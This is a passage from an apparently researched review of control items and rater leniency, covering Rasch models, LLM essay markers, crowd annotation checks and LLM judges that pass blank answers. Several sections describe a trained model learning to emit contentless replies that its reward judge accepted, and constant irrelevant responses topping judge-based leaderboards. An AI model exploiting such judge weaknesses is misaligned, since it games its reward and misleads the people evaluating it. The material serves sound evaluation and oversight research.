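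The cancellation is also why the method cannot detect leniency that all examiners share. If every examiner becomes one logit more lenient and every script becomes one logit worse, *B* − *C* stays the same, and so does every probability:

| | Script quality | Severity of A | Severity of B | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good script, stricter examiners | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Weaker script, more lenient examiners | 0 | −1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |

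No amount of ordinary marking could distinguish a panel of equally lenient examiners from a panel that marks to the right standard. Researchers have to choose a zero point for severity, and they often use the examiners' average. Equally lenient examiners would then all get a severity of zero, which looks ideal.

An always-pass rater on an otherwise normal panel is easy to spot, because whenever raters disagree about a script, this rater is among those who passed it. The rater's estimated severity therefore has no lower limit. But if everyone on the panel passes everything, there are no disagreements to compare, and a control item such as a blank page is needed to reveal the problem.

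A blank is nevertheless a poor way to fix the zero point for examiners who do read the scripts, because they will all fail it, whether they are strict or lenient. Fixing the zero point requires scripts nearer to the pass mark with agreed scores, such as the exam boards' seeds, and the result then depends on the standards of whoever agreed those scores.

### Language models marking essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of model judges mentioned earlier, used the many-facet Rasch model to study essay marking. Its author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. These were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli measured severity relative to the human scores, which were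 set as zero.

On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. The other ten were also harsher than the human markers. These five models show the range:

| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
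| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The correlations for all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a marker by correlation alone would not have revealed the 219-point spread. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and harshest models was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters of the same essays differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with just two people exaggerates the contrast, but a fairer measure of spread was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the human raters.

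The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and no one documented how strict those markers were. When Sunkavalli set the zero point at the models' average instead, the models' order and the 219-point spread stayed the same, as expected under the Rasch model. Only the claim that 11 models were harsher than people depends on the human scores. The order was also much less stable in English, where rewording the instructions changed it considerably.

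Models that are harsh on average can still be lenient toward very bad essays. On the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score, and on the strongest fifth they averaged 216 below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because human scores contain errors and the lowest-scoring group includes some essays that people had marked too low. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by using one human rater to sort them and the other to measure the models' errors. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

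This is a reason to test how the models treat worthless essays, but the audit did not do so. The ENEM sample excluded essays under 50 words, which removed any blanks.

Correcting a harsh scorer can create false passes. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed essays that humans had passed in 56% of the sample. Sunkavalli estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from the model's scores. These wrongful fails fell to 10% of all essays, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, because the correction added the same number of points to bad essays as to good ones.

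The correction also has to be redone whenever the model changes. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli studied five such changes and could usually detect four of them by having both versions mark the same 20 essays, but the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A blank essay would be useless for this, because a marker can become harsher without changing the score of an essay that already gets zero.

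### Meaningless essays and automatic scorers

Critics tested automatic essay scoring with worthless essays long before language models could mark. In 2001, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, published a study in which it invited writing experts to try to fool its scoring program, e-rater. Powers, Burstein and colleagues report in *Stumping E-Rater* that one contributor got the top score of 6 by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them 37 times.

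In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and some students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences. IntelliMetric, a commercial essay-scoring program, gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6. In 2019, the news site Motherboard submitted two BABEL essays to a GRE practice service that used the scoring program e-rater, and both got 4 out of 6.

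Programs of this kind relied heavily on measurable features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features correlate with quality when students are trying to write a good essay, so the programs could agree well with human markers on real scripts. BABEL's essays had these features but no meaning, so they exposed a fault that a blank page, which has neither, would not have.

ETS responded by training a program to recognise BABEL's output. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe it in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, and it was very accurate. But a detector trained on one generator does not make the scorer any better at judging meaning. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested newer scorers based on neural networks and found that replacing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower its score. Adding irrelevant text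 raised scores on average.

Testing programmes now commonly screen for essays that are very short, repetitive, off topic or copied from the question before accepting an automatic score, and may send them to a person. On the GRE, a trained reader and the e-rater program both score each essay. An essay that is off topic or consists of random keystrokes gets 0, while a blank gets a code for "no score". Researchers who submit a blank would need to decide in advance how to count that code, because leaving it out of an average would hide the result. In Texas, a program gives the first score to written answers in state tests, and people re-mark about a quarter of them, including those with low-confidence scores.

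The instructions for a language-model scorer can include the screen, as the German essay prompt described earlier does. With either kind of screen, a fluent, on-topic essay that never answers the question would test the scorer better than a BABEL essay.

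## Control items in annotation and listening studies

Researchers who pay people online to rate sentences, sounds or arguments often decide whose ratings to keep only after collecting them. They seldom use blank items to make that decision. Most use a deliberately damaged item or a question with a known answer, and some use no control items and look for patterns in the ratings that suggest carelessness.

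### Damaged translations

People who rate machine translations often disagree with their own earlier ratings. In 2007, WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems, had people rate how well translations kept the meaning, and kappa between two ratings by the same person was only 0.54. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues designed a procedure to get more reliable ratings from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

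The worker sees one translation at a time, below a reference translation of the same sentence, and moves a hundred-point slider to show how adequately the lower text expresses the meaning of the upper one. Workers can't go back to change a score. Each batch of 100 contains:

- 70 translations by the systems under test
- damaged versions of ten of these translations
- exact repeats of ten others
- the reference translations for another ten

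Workers give at least 40 other ratings between the two members of each pair, so they are unlikely to remember their first score. A program produces the damaged items, and WMT's version does this by replacing randomly chosen stretches of the text.

The researchers then test each worker's scores for statistical significance. The damaged versions must score significantly lower than the originals, and the repeats must not score significantly differently from the first time. A worker who gives everything 100 always meets the second condition. A worker who moves the slider at random usually meets it too, because two sets of random scores have about the same average. The researchers can therefore detect these workers only by comparing their scores for the damaged versions and the originals.

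A simple test of this kind counts a win each time a worker scores the original above its damaged version. With ten pairs, a worker needs at least nine wins for a result that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time. A worker who notices the damage 90% of the time, and scores the damaged version higher the other 10%, would reach nine wins in only 74% of batches. With 20 pairs, the requirement is 15 wins, which the same worker would reach 99% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each difference can do better, but ten pairs are still few for judging one worker.

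A damaged translation is closer to a near-miss than to a null submission, because much of it may still be right. The researchers don't have to decide its correct score, since they only compare it with the score the same worker gave the original. A lenient worker who gives the originals about 95 and the damaged versions about 80 therefore stays in the study. Graham and colleagues correct for leniency separately, by subtracting each worker's average score from that worker's ratings and dividing by the worker's standard deviation. This would not work for a worker who gives everything 100, because the standard deviation would be zero.

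*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that WMT's official measure has been a continuous-scale rating of adequacy since 2017, and that WMT relies on researchers and crowd workers because of its budget. A damaged sentence might affect its neighbours' scores if raters see whole passages, but not if they see each sentence alone. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* studies this by degrading some sentences in a passage and comparing the scores of the others.

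### Hidden references and anchors

Engineers who test audio compression use a reference and a degraded sample together. *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a test called MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). Listeners compare several versions of a recording, each about ten seconds long, and score them from 0 to 100. One version is the untouched original, which the listener also has as a labelled reference. Two others are anchors, made by removing all sound above 3.5 kHz for the low anchor and above 7 kHz for the mid-range one.

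The exclusion rule uses both the reference and the mid-range anchor. A listener should be left out who does either of the following on more than 15% of the test items:

- scores the hidden reference below 90
- scores the mid-range anchor above 90

With ten control items, a rater can make one mistake but is excluded for two, as under the two-of-ten rule. With six or fewer, one mistake is enough for exclusion.

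| What the listener gives every sample | Reference rule | Anchor rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | passes | fails | excluded |
| 50 | fails | passes | excluded |
| 90 | passes | passes | kept |

Only the anchor rule catches a listener who approves of everything, and only the reference rule catches one who marks everything down. A listener who gives every sample exactly 90 passes both, because the anchor rule flags only scores above 90 and the reference rule flags only scores below 90. Requiring each listener to score the reference higher than the anchor would catch this listener too.

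The ITU makes an exception when more than 25% of listeners score an item's mid-range anchor above 90. The filter may not have degraded that recording much, so nobody should be excluded on the basis of that item. This is sensible for a recording with little sound above 7 kHz, which filtering would leave almost unchanged. But if six of 20 listeners (30%) give everything 100, the exception applies to every item and none of the six is excluded. A laboratory could avoid this by measuring how much sound the filter removed from each recording instead of inferring it from the scores.

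A listener who can tell an original from a muffled copy may still not hear the difference between two good compression systems. ITU (2014) describes a further screening method that uses only the scores for the systems under test, leaving out the reference and the anchors. It measures how well each listener tells the systems apart, repeats earlier scores and agrees with the rest of the panel. A listener who gives everything 90 would do badly because identical scores don't distinguish between the systems.

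### Questions with known answers

Crowdsourcing researchers often mix "gold" questions, whose answers they already know, into the paid work. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, used them when collecting ratings of 6,257 short arguments on topics such as gambling and flu vaccination. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators said first whether it was for or against the topic, and then whether they would recommend it, as written, to a friend preparing a speech.

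At least a fifth of each annotator's judgments were on test questions. These covered only the first part of the task, whether the argument was for or against, because opinions about quality differ. An annotator could therefore read every argument, get all the test questions right, and still recommend everything. To catch this, the researchers discarded annotators who answered yes to at least 80% of the quality questions. They also discarded those who failed at least 20% of the test questions or agreed too little with others about which side an argument took.

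A limit on yes answers can exclude honest annotators. Suppose an annotator sincerely thinks that 70% of such arguments are good enough to recommend. A random set of 20 has a 24% chance of containing at least 16 that meet that standard, which would put the annotator over the limit. A null submission would better distinguish this annotator from one who passes everything. An annotator who recommends "Many people have talked about gambling for a very long time" as an argument for banning it is not applying any reasonable standard.

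Toledo and colleagues also asked annotators which of two arguments was better. Annotators could not pass both, so this format rules out raters who pass everything, though not those who answer at random. Average kappa was 0.42 for the pairs, compared with 0.1 for the yes-or-no judgments of quality. The test questions for pairs could address quality directly, but the researchers took the answers from earlier annotators' ratings, so the answer key was only as good as those ratings.

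*One Tool, Many Languages*, a program-rating study, included three contrived "canary" questions whose answers did not depend on crowd judgments. Workers scored each program from 1 to 5. A worker who gave every program a 5 would have passed the question with two identical programs but failed the two questions in which one version was plainly wrong. A worker who scored at random would have had about a 3% chance of passing all three.

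The questions with a wrong version were especially important because the study's hypothesis was that code rewritten by software is at most one point worse than code rewritten by people. A worker who gave everything the same score would have reported no difference and so supported the hypothesis. The researchers also designed these two questions to catch a tendency they had noticed in trial runs, where workers favoured simple programs even when these were incorrect. A time limit would have been a poor substitute because, although rejected work usually took less time, many workers who failed the contrived questions were much slower than the fastest workers who passed.

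### Finding careless raters without control items

If several people rate the same items, a statistical model can estimate the correct answers and each rater's reliability together. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers are unrelated to the truth. For yes-or-no labels, their score for each rater is:

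spammer score = (TPR + TNR − 1)²

A perfect rater scores 1, and a spammer scores 0 whether they pass everything or answer at random. Squaring the expression also gives a high score to a rater who gets everything backwards, whose answers researchers can still use by reversing them.

Calculating the score requires knowing which responses are valid, and the researchers don't know this. The basic algorithm, which dates from 1979, first treats the share of raters who passed each response as the probability that the response is valid. It uses these probabilities to estimate each rater's TPR and TNR, uses those rates to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Raykar and Yu add a penalty that grows for raters whose score is near zero, and drop a rater when the penalty passes a threshold.

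In one simulation, five fairly good raters and up to 100 spammers labelled 100 items. The new algorithm identified almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for the basic one. The simulated spammers answered independently of each other, as the model assumes. The model also assumes that each rater has one accuracy for all valid items and another for all invalid items, so it doesn't fit a rater who rejects blanks but passes near-misses.

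The method can still work when most raters pass everything. Suppose five people rate a batch in which half the responses are invalid, and the careful raters among them make no mistakes. The table shows the probability that the basic algorithm assigns to an invalid response being valid.

| Raters | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 always pass, 2 careful | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
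| 4 always pass, 1 careful | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 always pass | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A simple majority vote would pass every response whether two, one or none of the five raters are careful. With two careful raters, the algorithm identifies the correct verdicts because both raters fail the same responses, which would be unlikely if they were guessing. With only one, no other rater confirms the failures, so the estimate never changes. If all five always pass, the ratings are equally consistent with every response being perfect.

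Raters who share a bad rule are harder to detect than raters who pass everything. If three of the five pass only responses longer than a page, they also fail the same responses. The algorithm would probably treat their verdicts as correct and rate the two careful readers as unreliable. The 14 model judges described earlier had a similar weakness, because they often missed the same errors.

MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, uses a simpler model of the rater. On each item, a rater either gives the correct answer, with probability *θ*, or ignores the item and picks an answer according to a personal habit. If *h* is the share of passes among these habitual answers, then:

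TPR = *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*h*

TNR = *θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *h*)

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives exactly *θ*, so for yes-or-no labels MACE's measure of trustworthiness is the same quantity that Raykar and Yu square. In MACE, *h* can take any value, and Hovy and colleagues also tested the model on random answers, although Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* that it considers only raters who always select one preferred answer.

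On three sets of real annotations, one version of MACE produced trust scores that correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with how often each annotator was right. Annotators' average kappa with the others correlated less closely, at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13, the last on a task where nearly everyone was right nearly all the time. In simulations with 20 annotators, MACE could recover the correct labels even when fewer than half were good, but it needed more good annotators when the rest always chose the first label than when they answered at random.

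MACE starts by assuming that valid and invalid responses are equally likely. If every rater passes everything, the most likely explanation under its basic form, without the extra assumptions that Hovy and colleagues add, is that all the raters are ignoring the work. The result would be the same for a careful panel that had received only good work. Null submissions could distinguish these panels, and MACE can use them because it accepts known answers for some items. Hovy and colleagues found that even a small number of known answers improved its accuracy.

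### When exclusion removes honest raters

A rater can fail a control item without being careless. In *Crowd-Assisted Polyp Annotation of Virtual Colonoscopy Videos*, Park, Nadeem and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to draw boxes around possible polyps in videos of the colon. They also added five smiley faces to each video for workers to box, and discarded a worker's results for a video unless all five boxes were right. This removed 57 of 562 completed videos (10%).

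The faces were easy to recognise, but the rule was strict. If careful workers missed each face 2% of the time, they would miss at least one in 9.6% of videos, nearly the whole share removed. A box also had to match the correct one closely, so a worker who saw a face but drew a box three times too large would have failed. Some of the 57 probably came from people who had not tried, but it is impossible to tell how many from the smileys alone. For listening tests, ITU recommends investigating unusual scores before deleting them, by checking the equipment, reviewing a recording of the session or asking the listener.

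Excluding raters does more harm when people can reasonably disagree, because it can remove a minority's opinions along with the careless answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on two datasets that still included raters earlier checks had identified as spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences of such work. The researchers ranked the raters with three agreement-based methods (MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth), then removed increasing numbers from the bottom.

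The filters were most accurate when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, the average answers moved further from those of the genuine raters, and the remaining opinions were generally less varied. On the survey of workers, no filter was ever more accurate than removing nobody.

That last comparison is a harder test for filters than it sounds. Keeping everyone is like passing every response, and on the harmful-language data it is right about 104 of 123 people, or 85%. A filter that removed 19 people, eight of them spammers, would be only 82% accurate, even though it caught nearly three times as many spammers as removing 19 people at random would. The changes in the answers are stronger evidence against heavy filtering, because they do not depend on this accuracy measure.

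The filters failed partly because most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who answered at random, all three methods found them fairly well. Simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer were much harder to find, because they agree with other people more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. MACE identified them perfectly in the harmful-language data but did worse than removing nobody in the survey. The study covers only two datasets, and its spammer labels came from earlier checks that may have mislabeled some people.

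Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers. An unmistakable null submission is such a question. People can honestly disagree about whether a joke is harmful or an argument persuasive, but hardly anyone could sincerely believe that a blank page answers an exam question. Excluding raters who repeatedly pass blanks is therefore much less likely to remove a minority opinion than excluding those who disagree with the majority. It will also catch fewer people, since many careless raters would notice a blank.

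The correct answer to the null must also differ from the answer a careless rater would give out of habit. In the harmful-language task, a blank item contains nothing harmful, so someone who answers "No" to everything would get it right. Catching that person would require an obviously harmful item. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers running an opinion survey would need a different kind of question, such as one that tells people which option to choose.

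## Language models as judges of empty answers

A language model judge can accept an empty answer even when it has been given the correct one. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a November study of mathematical reasoning, used cases with known verdicts, including 100 empty answers, to test the language model that marked its final answers. The model accepted three of the empty answers, although it had been instructed to reject placeholders, refusals and incomplete answers.

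The grader made no other mistakes. It accepted every correct answer in unusual notation and rejected every wrong answer, including 36 whole numbers that were off by one. Unexpectedly, it handled near-misses better than blanks. Three passes in 100 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The errors did not affect the study's results because a separate program marks empty answers wrong.

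Many graders have some protection against passing empty answers, either in a filter or in the prompt. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test of how reliably models correct the format of an answer, tells its judge to give zero to any answer that is empty or contains only spaces, punctuation or garbled text.

Some judges compare two answers instead of marking one. A null submission for such a judge can be a pair of identical answers, which the judge should call a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave three models 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, and all three called every pair a tie. But when both answers were empty or contained only spaces, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, picked a winner all 80 times.

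This model never invented a preference on ordinary text, but combining the three kinds of pair would give it an error rate of 67% (80 out of 120) and suggest that it often does. Researchers should therefore report blanks separately from other nulls. The 80 errors also provide far less evidence than 80 independent errors would, because Usami and colleagues used one prompt for all the empty pairs and one for all the pairs of spaces, with the randomness in the model's output turned off.

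*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that giving the same irrelevant response to every question achieved top-ranked scores on leaderboards that use language models as judges.

### A single blank space

The most detailed measurements of how judges treat empty answers come from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each response with the correct answer. They discovered the problem when the model's responses shrank to a few words with no reasoning or answer and the judge kept rewarding them.

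The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses without content, including a single blank space. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and the response, and had to decide, yes or no, whether the response matched the correct answer. The questions came from five sets: factual and commonsense questions (Multi-subject RLVR), open-domain questions (NaturalReasoning), grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), high-school mathematics (MATH) and competition mathematics (AIME).

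The table shows how often each judge passed the blank space. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare ordinary answers with a correct one.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 95.0% |
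| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% | 94.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 3.1% | 89.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.9% | 37.6% | 24.9% | 49.4% | 13.9% | 80.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.8% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 28.6% | 53.4% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 67.7% |

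These rates describe older models, and the much stronger ones their developers have since released may pass far fewer blank answers. But o1, GPT-4o and Claude 4 were among the best judges available at the time, and LLaMA3-70B would have given a score of 95% on AIME to a system that answered nothing.

A judge's pass rate for blanks on one set of questions poorly predicted its rate on another. Claude 4 passed no blanks on the factual and commonsense questions but more than half of those on MATH and AIME. GPT-4o passed 35.9% on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and 3.9% on competition problems. If a researcher had tested GPT-4o with ten blanks and rejected it for passing two or more, it would have been rejected about 24% of the time on the factual and commonsense questions and 92% of the time on GSM8K. A floor check should therefore use the same questions as the study.

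Qwen2.5-72B passed more blanks than Qwen2.5-7B on all five sets, even though it agreed more closely with human judgments on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.80). Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, which their developers had trained specifically for this kind of marking, also passed many blanks.

Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on all ten contentless responses. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, passed the fewest. But its kappa with human judgments was only 0.10, so a researcher using this test alone would have chosen a judge that was almost useless on real answers. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-pass rates and agreed well with human judgments. False-pass rates rose again in the two largest models.

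A newer model isn't always a better judge of ordinary answers, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested how accurately models picked the better of two answers, comparing neighbouring sizes of one model family and successive releases of another. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, both between the two smallest models.

### Why a judge might pass a blank

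The judge may pass contentless responses because it solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the correct answer, and doesn't properly consider the response. If so, hiding the question should reduce false passes, because the judge would have nothing to solve. When Zhao and colleagues hid the question from Qwen2.5-72B, its average false-pass rate over the ten contentless responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

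Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 could solve the easy arithmetic problems and passed more blanks on them than on competition problems, which also fits the explanation. The explanation fits Claude 4 and LLaMA3-70B less well, since both passed more blanks on the competition problems. Hiding the question is practical only for some tasks. A judge can compare two numbers without the question, but often needs it to decide whether two sentences give the same answer.

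Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false passes. Across all five sets and ten responses, the average false-pass rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

A judge that passes blank answers can distort a study's results even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a system answers 60% of the questions on MATH correctly and returns nothing for the other 40% because it runs out of time. If the judge accepts every correct answer and 57.7% of the blanks, which was Claude 4's rate for blanks on that set, the system would score 83%. Researchers could avoid this error by marking empty answers wrong before the judge sees them.

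### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on contentless responses labelled as wrong. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had marked right or wrong. They took 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. That sentence typically describes what the solution will do, such as find a median, without doing it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "no" and added them to the original set.

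None of the new examples matched any of the ten test responses, so judging a blank space correctly would show that the training had generalised. The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Highest pass rate on blanks in any set | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None as a judge | 23.8% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 0.80 |
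| 160,000 marked responses | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 0.90 |

The extra examples hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which fell by about half a percentage point on VerifyBench and rose by nearly two on the harder version. Accuracy matters here because a judge could also learn to reject blanks by rejecting more of everything. A larger model with 32 billion parameters, trained in the same way, passed at most 3.9% of blanks in any set. After training, its accuracy was higher on both versions of VerifyBench, though its agreement with people, measured by kappa, fell from 0.88 to 0.87.

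Ordinary training as a judge accounted for much of the improvement on blanks. After training on the 160,000 marked responses alone, the smaller model passed 0.2% of blanks or fewer on four of the five sets, and the additional sentences mainly fixed the fifth, NaturalReasoning. The model improved even though its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which passed many blanks itself. A judge can give useful labels to real attempts and still misjudge a response unlike any of them.

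The repaired 7-billion-parameter model judged blank answers almost perfectly but still gave the wrong verdict on 15.6% of the answers in VerifyBench-Hard. Testing it only on blanks would not reveal these errors.

### Judges that give everyone the same score

A judge that gives every response zero passes a floor check perfectly. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, includes an example. With a strict marking prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave all 1,038 students zero on both the first and second questions of one exam. It would correctly have given a blank script zero on those questions too.

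The marking policy in the prompt mattered much more than the word "strict". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's average error was 10.40 points when the researchers described the marker as fair but kept the harsh policy, compared with 4.57 under a neutral prompt. A harsh adjective without the policy made little difference to any of the five models tested.

A judge that compares answers can similarly look careful by calling everything a tie. In a second experiment, Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 102 pairs of identical answers, and it never preferred one answer over the other, whether its instructions were neutral or strict. When the two answers differed, it chose the better one 82.4% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 58.8% of the time, counting ties as misses, with strict ones.

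Researchers can look for constant scores without any control items. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small language models, each with three different amounts of data, to give students feedback on patient scenarios. Five judges scored 200 responses from each of the six resulting versions on seven qualities. Six qualities, including correctness and relevance, had a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

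GPT-6.1 Sol gave all 200 responses from four of the six versions a perfect score for following instructions. Granite-4.2-30B gave every response from two versions a perfect score for relevance and every response from one version a perfect score for safety. The researchers flagged these scores but kept them.

A judge may give all 200 responses full marks because they deserve them. That seems a reasonable explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol's constant scores. The other two versions of the coach sometimes ran on until they reached the length limit, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave these overlong responses much lower scores for following instructions, averaging 0.714. It could evidently recognise poor responses, and the four versions with perfect scores had produced no overlong ones. Granite-4.2-30B's perfect scores for relevance are harder to trust, since it gave the overlong responses an average of 0.979.

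### Damaging answers by degrees

The 35 overlong responses also allowed a graded check, which tests whether a judge gives lower scores to work that is damaged but not empty. The length limit had cut them off, and nearly all consisted of feedback followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text. DeShong and colleagues compared the scores of these responses with those of the 365 others from the same two versions of the coach.

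| Judge | Instruction following: cut off / other | Relevance: cut off / other | Correctness: cut off / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.814 / 0.838 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.636 / 0.679 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.883 / 0.926 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.743 / 0.799 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.936 / 0.935 |

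All five judges lowered their scores for following instructions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.68 and Granite-4.2-30B only 0.17. Four judges also lowered their relevance scores sharply. Correctness scores barely changed, which may be right if the advice at the start of the responses was sound. GPT-6.1 Sol made a clearer error on completeness, scoring the cut-off responses slightly higher than the complete ones (0.807 against 0.781).

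This comparison is rough. The cut-off responses all came from one of the two student models and dealt with different scenarios from the rest, so they might have scored differently even if they had been complete. No dental expert has graded them, and nobody decided in advance how far each score should fall.

Researchers have more control over the damage when they cause it themselves. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested a model judge that scores the reasoning a language model writes before giving an answer. The judge gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

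The researchers began with a very good solution to a chemistry problem and made it worse in steps. To lower legibility, they replaced the explanations with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, until only random characters were left. To lower coverage, they removed more and more of the working, until the text only stated an intention to solve the problem. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually gave every version the score they expected. But they had revised its prompt in response to earlier results on the same examples, so this result is weak evidence that it would score other text as well.

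For a broader test, they took correct solutions to difficult questions and damaged them automatically. Some changes made the text hard to read, such as encoding it, translating it into a fictional language or switching languages every few words. Others removed paragraphs or an important step, or replaced all the reasoning with an empty string. The original solutions scored close to 100% on both legibility and coverage. The changes aimed at legibility lowered the legibility score to between 0% and 50%, depending on their severity. The removals lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

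A legibility score of 50% for damaged text may not be too generous, because the scoring guide gives 2 out of 4 to a mix of languages. An empty string deserves zero for coverage, but it has no text to judge as legible or illegible. Researchers who use an empty string to test several scores should check that each score has a correct value for it.

The test with damaged texts made the study's main result more believable. When Emmons and colleagues used the judge to score five reasoning models, the averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. A judge that gave everything full marks would have produced almost the same figures, but the test ruled out that explanation. It does not show that the judge would notice every kind of unclear reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that models may produce kinds they did not try.

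### Seven planted faults

Alexander had language models write and grade data science projects, and tested whether the graders would notice particular errors. He took one finished project that ran properly and scored well, made seven copies, and planted a different fault in each. Seven models graded the original and every copy three times. The table shows the average scores from all seven graders and from four of them.

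| Version of the project | All seven | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded earthquake data | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
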